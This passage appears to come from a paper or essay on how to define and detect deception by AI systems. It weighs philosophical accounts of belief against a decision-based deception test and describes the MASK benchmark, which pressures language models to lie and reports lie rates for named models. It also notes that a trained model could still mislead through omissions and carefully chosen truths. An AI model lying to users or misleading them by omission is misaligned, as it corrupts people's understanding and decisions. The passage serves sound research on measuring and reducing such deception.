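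Strawson, in *Mental Reality*, defines a mental being as one capable of experience, whatever else it can do, but presents the central role of experience as an intuition rather than an argument. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000) replies to the weather watchers without giving up the link between belief and behaviour. On this account, believing something means having enough of the dispositions that we associate with the belief. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to go there for a beer, but will also tend to feel surprised if the fridge is empty, and to conclude that there is beer in the house. A person with a good excuse can fail to show one of these dispositions and still have the belief. Joe may believe there is beer in the fridge but not offer his guest one because he is stingy. The weather watchers' excuse is that they can't act,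 but they would still be surprised if the rain they expected didn't come.

This reply successfully defends Schwitzgebel's account but not the decision-based test, which relies only on what the target would choose, not on surprise or inference.

The philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek proposed a similar case in 2007, in which the believer can act but has no desires. A Zen monk looks across a valley and believes that Mount Everest, not K2, is on the other side, but is indifferent among all things. Nothing the monk could learn would be a reason to choose differently. Changing the prizes wouldn't help, because they are all worth the same to the monk.

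In *Betting against the Zen Monk*, Elliott (2019) agrees that the monk refutes any account on which a person's beliefs are nothing more than their current preferences. The problem isn't limited to the monk, because under most decision theories some more ordinary sets of preferences also fit several sets of beliefs. David Lewis had earlier suggested considering how people's preferences would change if they received new evidence, but that doesn't help with the monk, who would stay indifferent whatever the evidence.

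Elliott solves this by keeping the beliefs fixed and changing the desires. He imagines a robot that stores its beliefs in one compartment and its desires in another. Investigators hold the belief compartment in one state, put the desire compartment into every possible state, and record what the robot would choose each time. The whole pattern of choices identifies the beliefs, even if the robot currently wants nothing.

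Suppose two monks, Zee and Zed, have credences of 0.9 and 0.6 that the mountain is Everest. Both want money, and each can have either 75p or a ticket that pays £1 if the mountain is Everest. The ticket is worth 90p on average to Zee and 60p to Zed, so Zee takes the ticket and Zed takes the cash.

The solution works only if money is worth the same to the monks whatever the mountain is, a condition that matters for the war game too. If Zed valued money six times as much when the mountain was Everest, Zed would make the same choices as Zee in every such bet, for the same reason that the modeller couldn't distinguish targets A and B.

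Elliott also accepts that beliefs do more than guide choices. For example, an athlete may perform badly because of low confidence. Elliott suggests giving each role of belief a weight. If three roles had weights of 3, 2 and 1, and a state needed a total of 4 to count as the belief, it would have to fill the first role and at least one other. He thinks the link with preferences is like the first role, partly because it explains why we can measure credences with numbers.

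So belief can be closely tied to preference even if the monk is possible. The weather watchers are a harder case for Elliott, because they could have preferences only if a preference is an attitude rather than a disposition to choose, and Elliott leaves open which it is. But this reply is about what belief is, and a modeller can use it only by changing what the target wants without changing what it thinks, which may be possible with software. Ward and colleagues' test gives the target more information but doesn't change its desires, so it still can't detect the monk's beliefs.

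### Different beliefs that lead to the same choice

Suppose a user must either open or delete a file. An AI says that the file contains a virus, when it contains spyware. The user deletes the file, and would still delete it after learning only that it contained no virus, because the warning would leave them worried about what else it might contain. The user's choice doesn't depend on whether there is a virus, so the test attributes no belief about viruses to them and misses their false belief that the file contains one.

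The modeller can detect this mistake by adding options. If the user can also run a virus cleaner or change their passwords, a user who expects a virus will run the cleaner, and a user who knows there is no virus will change their passwords. The test then attributes the false belief.

Adding options doesn't help when two propositions are true in exactly the same settings. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, Joe knows that his fridge is full of Budweiser but doesn't think Budweiser is a type of beer. If the model includes no other beer, "there is Budweiser in the fridge" is true exactly when "there is beer in the fridge" is, so any bet that pays out on one also pays out on the other. Joe might accept a bet described as a bet on Budweiser and refuse the same bet described as a bet on beer, but the model has only one option for both. The model also assumes that the players understand the game,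 so Joe couldn't learn one of these facts without learning the other.

Schwitzgebel can distinguish the two beliefs because Joe would say that there is Budweiser in the fridge and deny that there is beer. But the account doesn't always give a yes-or-no answer. In another example, a child reads that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 but isn't sure whether the Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. We might say that she believes what she read if we want to know how she will do in a quiz on dates, but not if we want to know whether she understands that Europeans landed there.

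That seems a fair description of the child. But to apply a definition of deception, we need to know whether the target has a false belief, so anyone who combined the definition with Schwitzgebel's account would first have to decide which of the child's dispositions matter.

### Falsehoods that could not have been true

Suppose an AI tells a student that 391, which is 17 × 23, is a prime number, and the student uses it in an exercise that calls for a prime. To apply the test, the modeller has to work out what the student would do on learning that 391 is prime. But 391 isn't prime in any setting, so the student's policy can specify anything for that case without affecting the payoffs. Whether the student counts as believing that 391 is prime therefore depends on an arbitrary detail of the policy.

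The test has the same problem with logical truths. It may or may not attribute to the target the belief that the speaker is either strong or not strong, depending on how the target's policy responds to impossible news. Changing the payoffs can't fix this, because no payoff can reward a choice in a setting that doesn't exist.

This case is simple on Schwitzgebel's account, because the student will say that 391 is prime, rely on that claim in later steps, and feel surprised to see 391 factorised. A functionalist can also attribute to the student a high credence in an impossible claim, since Elliott doesn't assume that people's credences are always consistent. Both replies succeed, but neither supplies the missing setting.

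The modeller can substitute a closely related proposition that could have been either true or false, such as "the answer key lists 391 as prime". A student who knew that the key listed 391 as prime would use it, and one who knew that it didn't would pick another number. This is a good substitute unless the student expects a misprint.

Some claims could be true or false, but nobody could ever find out which. For example, a chatbot might tell a widow that her husband's last thoughts were of her. A modeller can easily build a game in which the widow knows whether this is true, but can only guess what she would do if she learned that it was false. It would be more sensible to ask her whether she believes it.

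### Beliefs about the speaker's honesty

In the war game, the speaker's signal is truthful if the speaker defends when strong or retreats when weak. Once the target has seen the speaker defend, "the signal is truthful" is true exactly when the speaker is strong. According to the test, the target therefore believes the signal is truthful, even though it knows that the speaker would have defended even if weak.

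A speaker's honesty depends on its policy, not just on one signal, so the modeller can represent it with a variable for whether the speaker is honest or a bluffer that always defends. At the original payoffs, the target holds back after a defence from either kind of speaker, so the test gives no basis for attributing to it a belief about honesty. If the payoff for attacking a weak speaker is 19, the target would hold back against a known honest speaker and attack a known bluffer. Its choice then partly reveals how far it trusts the speaker.

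The modeller can't use the stakes to tell whether the target thinks the speaker is sincere, because sincerity depends on the speaker's beliefs, and Ward and colleagues' games have no variable for those. Suppose two users ignore an AI's claim that a file is safe. One thinks the AI is lying, and the other thinks it has made an honest mistake. A functionalist would point out that they are likely to act differently later. The first may doubt everything else the AI says, while the second may accept its next answer on another subject.

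This reply works if the conversation continues and the modeller can represent what the speaker believes, as in Foxabbott and colleagues' framework of games within games. It is less helpful if the user never speaks to the AI again, because the user's suspicion might then show only in how they feel about the AI or what they say about it.

### Preventing harmful decisions

Most of these losses don't matter to someone who only wants to stop users from opening dangerous files. A false belief that would never lead a user to open one can't cause that harm. The modeller needs to know what the user will do and what they would do if they knew the truth, and the test compares the two.

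For this purpose, the modeller could even use Ward and colleagues' 2022 definition, which leaves out belief and also covers users who hedge. Either way, the modeller should consider the user's later decisions as well as the current one.

Not all harm results from a decision, however. If a chatbot falsely tells a runner that she has no chance of winning, she may still enter the race and try her best, but lose because her lack of confidence slows her down. She makes the same choices she would have made if she had known the truth, so a test based only on choices will miss that the lie caused her defeat.

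### Protecting a person's understanding

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot how likely a treatment is to work. The chatbot knows that the chance is 20% but says it is 80%. There is only one treatment, and the patient would take it at either figure. Because the patient's decision doesn't respond to the truth, the patient counts as having no belief under the test, and the chatbot doesn't count as deceptive.

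Most people would say that the chatbot deceived the patient, who now has a badly mistaken idea of the future. The modeller could look for another decision that the lie affected, such as whether to write a will, but the patient can reasonably object to the lie even if there isn't one. If the aim is to protect people's understanding for its own sake, the modeller has to ask the patient what chance they now expect, or estimate it with something like belief misalignment.

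The decision-based test could still be useful as a warning, because a false belief that changes a decision usually deserves attention. But passing the test doesn't show that a chatbot leaves people well informed.

### Assigning blame

Under the decision-based definition, whether a speaker counts as a deceiver can depend on how cautious its target is. If an AI tells two users the same lie about a file, and one opens the file while the other scans it, the AI counts as deceiving only the user who opened it. That may be the right result for deciding who must pay for the damage, but it is a poor guide to how badly the AI behaved, since it did the same thing both times.

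The definition can also wrongly classify a speaker as deceptive, such as the weak speaker that prevented an attack by accurately describing how bad a war would be.

We can blame a speaker for lying, and for any loss the lie caused, without finding out whether the victim fully believed it. The victim's belief matters only if we want to say the speaker succeeded in deceiving someone. In that case, the victim's own account is probably better evidence than a single choice the victim made.

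### Judging only what the speaker says

Developers often test models on questions where nobody will act on the answers, so there is no decision by a target to examine. They can instead compare the model's answers with its own beliefs.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, do this with over 1,500 examples. Each is built around a factual proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers first give the model a prompt that pressures it to state a falsehood, for instance in a press statement. They then ask about the same fact neutrally three times. If the proposition has a yes-or-no answer, they also ask two indirect questions to check that its answers are consistent. Another language model works out which version of the proposition each response supports.

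MASK counts a statement made under pressure as a lie when it contradicts the belief inferred from the model's answers to neutral questions. It doesn't count evasive answers as lies, or cases where the model has no consistent belief. An honest mistake is not a lie either, because the model believes what it says.

This approach also infers belief from behaviour, but it avoids the distinctness problem because the belief and the statement come from separate responses, so either could change without the other.

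Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Grok 2 in 63%. These models were current in early 2025, so we can't use these figures to judge the best models now. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). With a test that only marked answers right or wrong, researchers could easily have mistaken the larger models' knowledge for honesty.

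Two checks suggest the method works fairly well. Hand labels for 150 examples matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o about its earlier statements in a way meant to remove the pressure to lie, and its answers about whether it had lied agreed with MASK's labels in 83.6% of cases. But this second check, like the measure of belief, assumes the model is honest when it isn't under pressure. A model that told the same lie in both situations would count as honest but inaccurate.

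In one category of examples, MASK doesn't elicit the model's belief. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that the prompt in these examples privately gives the model the relevant facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. This approach assumes that the model believes those facts.

### What a speaker-only test gives up

MASK doesn't measure whether anyone was misled, or how badly. In some examples, a user asks the model to write disinformation. The user knows what they asked for, so any victim would be a later reader who isn't part of the test. Ren and colleagues wrote the prompts so that a false answer could plausibly mislead someone, but they don't check whether the model intended to mislead anyone.

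MASK also leaves out omissions and true statements that mislead. It would not flag the senders in Sutter's experiment who told the truth because they expected receivers to disbelieve it, or Mary, who told John about Valentino's illness instead of her date with Valentino.

The table compares the decision-based definition with a test that, like MASK, looks for a contradiction between a speaker's statement and its belief.

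| Case | Deception by the decision-based definition? | Statement contradicts belief? |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot overstates the patient's chances, and the patient would have the treatment anyway | No | Yes |
| The estate agent lies to the carpenter, who sees through it | No | Yes |
| A weak speaker defends in the war game | Yes | There is no statement |
| A sender tells the truth, expecting distrust, and the receiver picks the worse option | Yes | No |
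| Michael, who has no idea whether a bridge is safe, gets Gertrude to cross a dangerous one | Yes | No, as he has no belief about it |
| The umpire sincerely makes a wrong call | No | No |

The bridge case is a particular concern with language models, which can sound confident about things they don't know. If a model answers the neutral questions inconsistently, it can't lie by MASK's standard, however firmly it then asserts one of those answers to a user. On Carson's account, it could still deceive that user.

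### Training a model to be honest

In the two games where Sahbane and colleagues tested their shield, a lie that had no effect on the target's choice would have earned the speaker nothing. A developer training a chatbot usually can't rely on this, because people may reward a comforting or impressive answer that they never act on. A shield based on decisions would then let the chatbot overstate a patient's chances.

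A speaker-only measure suits this purpose better because it penalises a lie whether or not the listener acts on it. It also doesn't require the developer to know what millions of users want. Ren and colleagues tried two ways of making older Llama 2 models more honest, but neither stopped the models from lying. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the 7-billion-parameter model's honesty score by 12.2% and the 13-billion-parameter model's by 8.8%. Training the models to bring their internal activity closer to what it was under an honest prompt raised the scores by 6.6% and 13.1%, respectively.

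A model trained only to avoid contradicting its beliefs could still learn to mislead people with omissions and carefully chosen truths. The decision-based test can detect some of these cases because it doesn't depend on whether the speaker's message was true. A developer could therefore penalise every statement that contradicts the model's beliefs and also run the decision-based test on simulated users whose payoffs are known. A chatbot that misled the patient by mentioning only the treatment's successes would still pass both checks.
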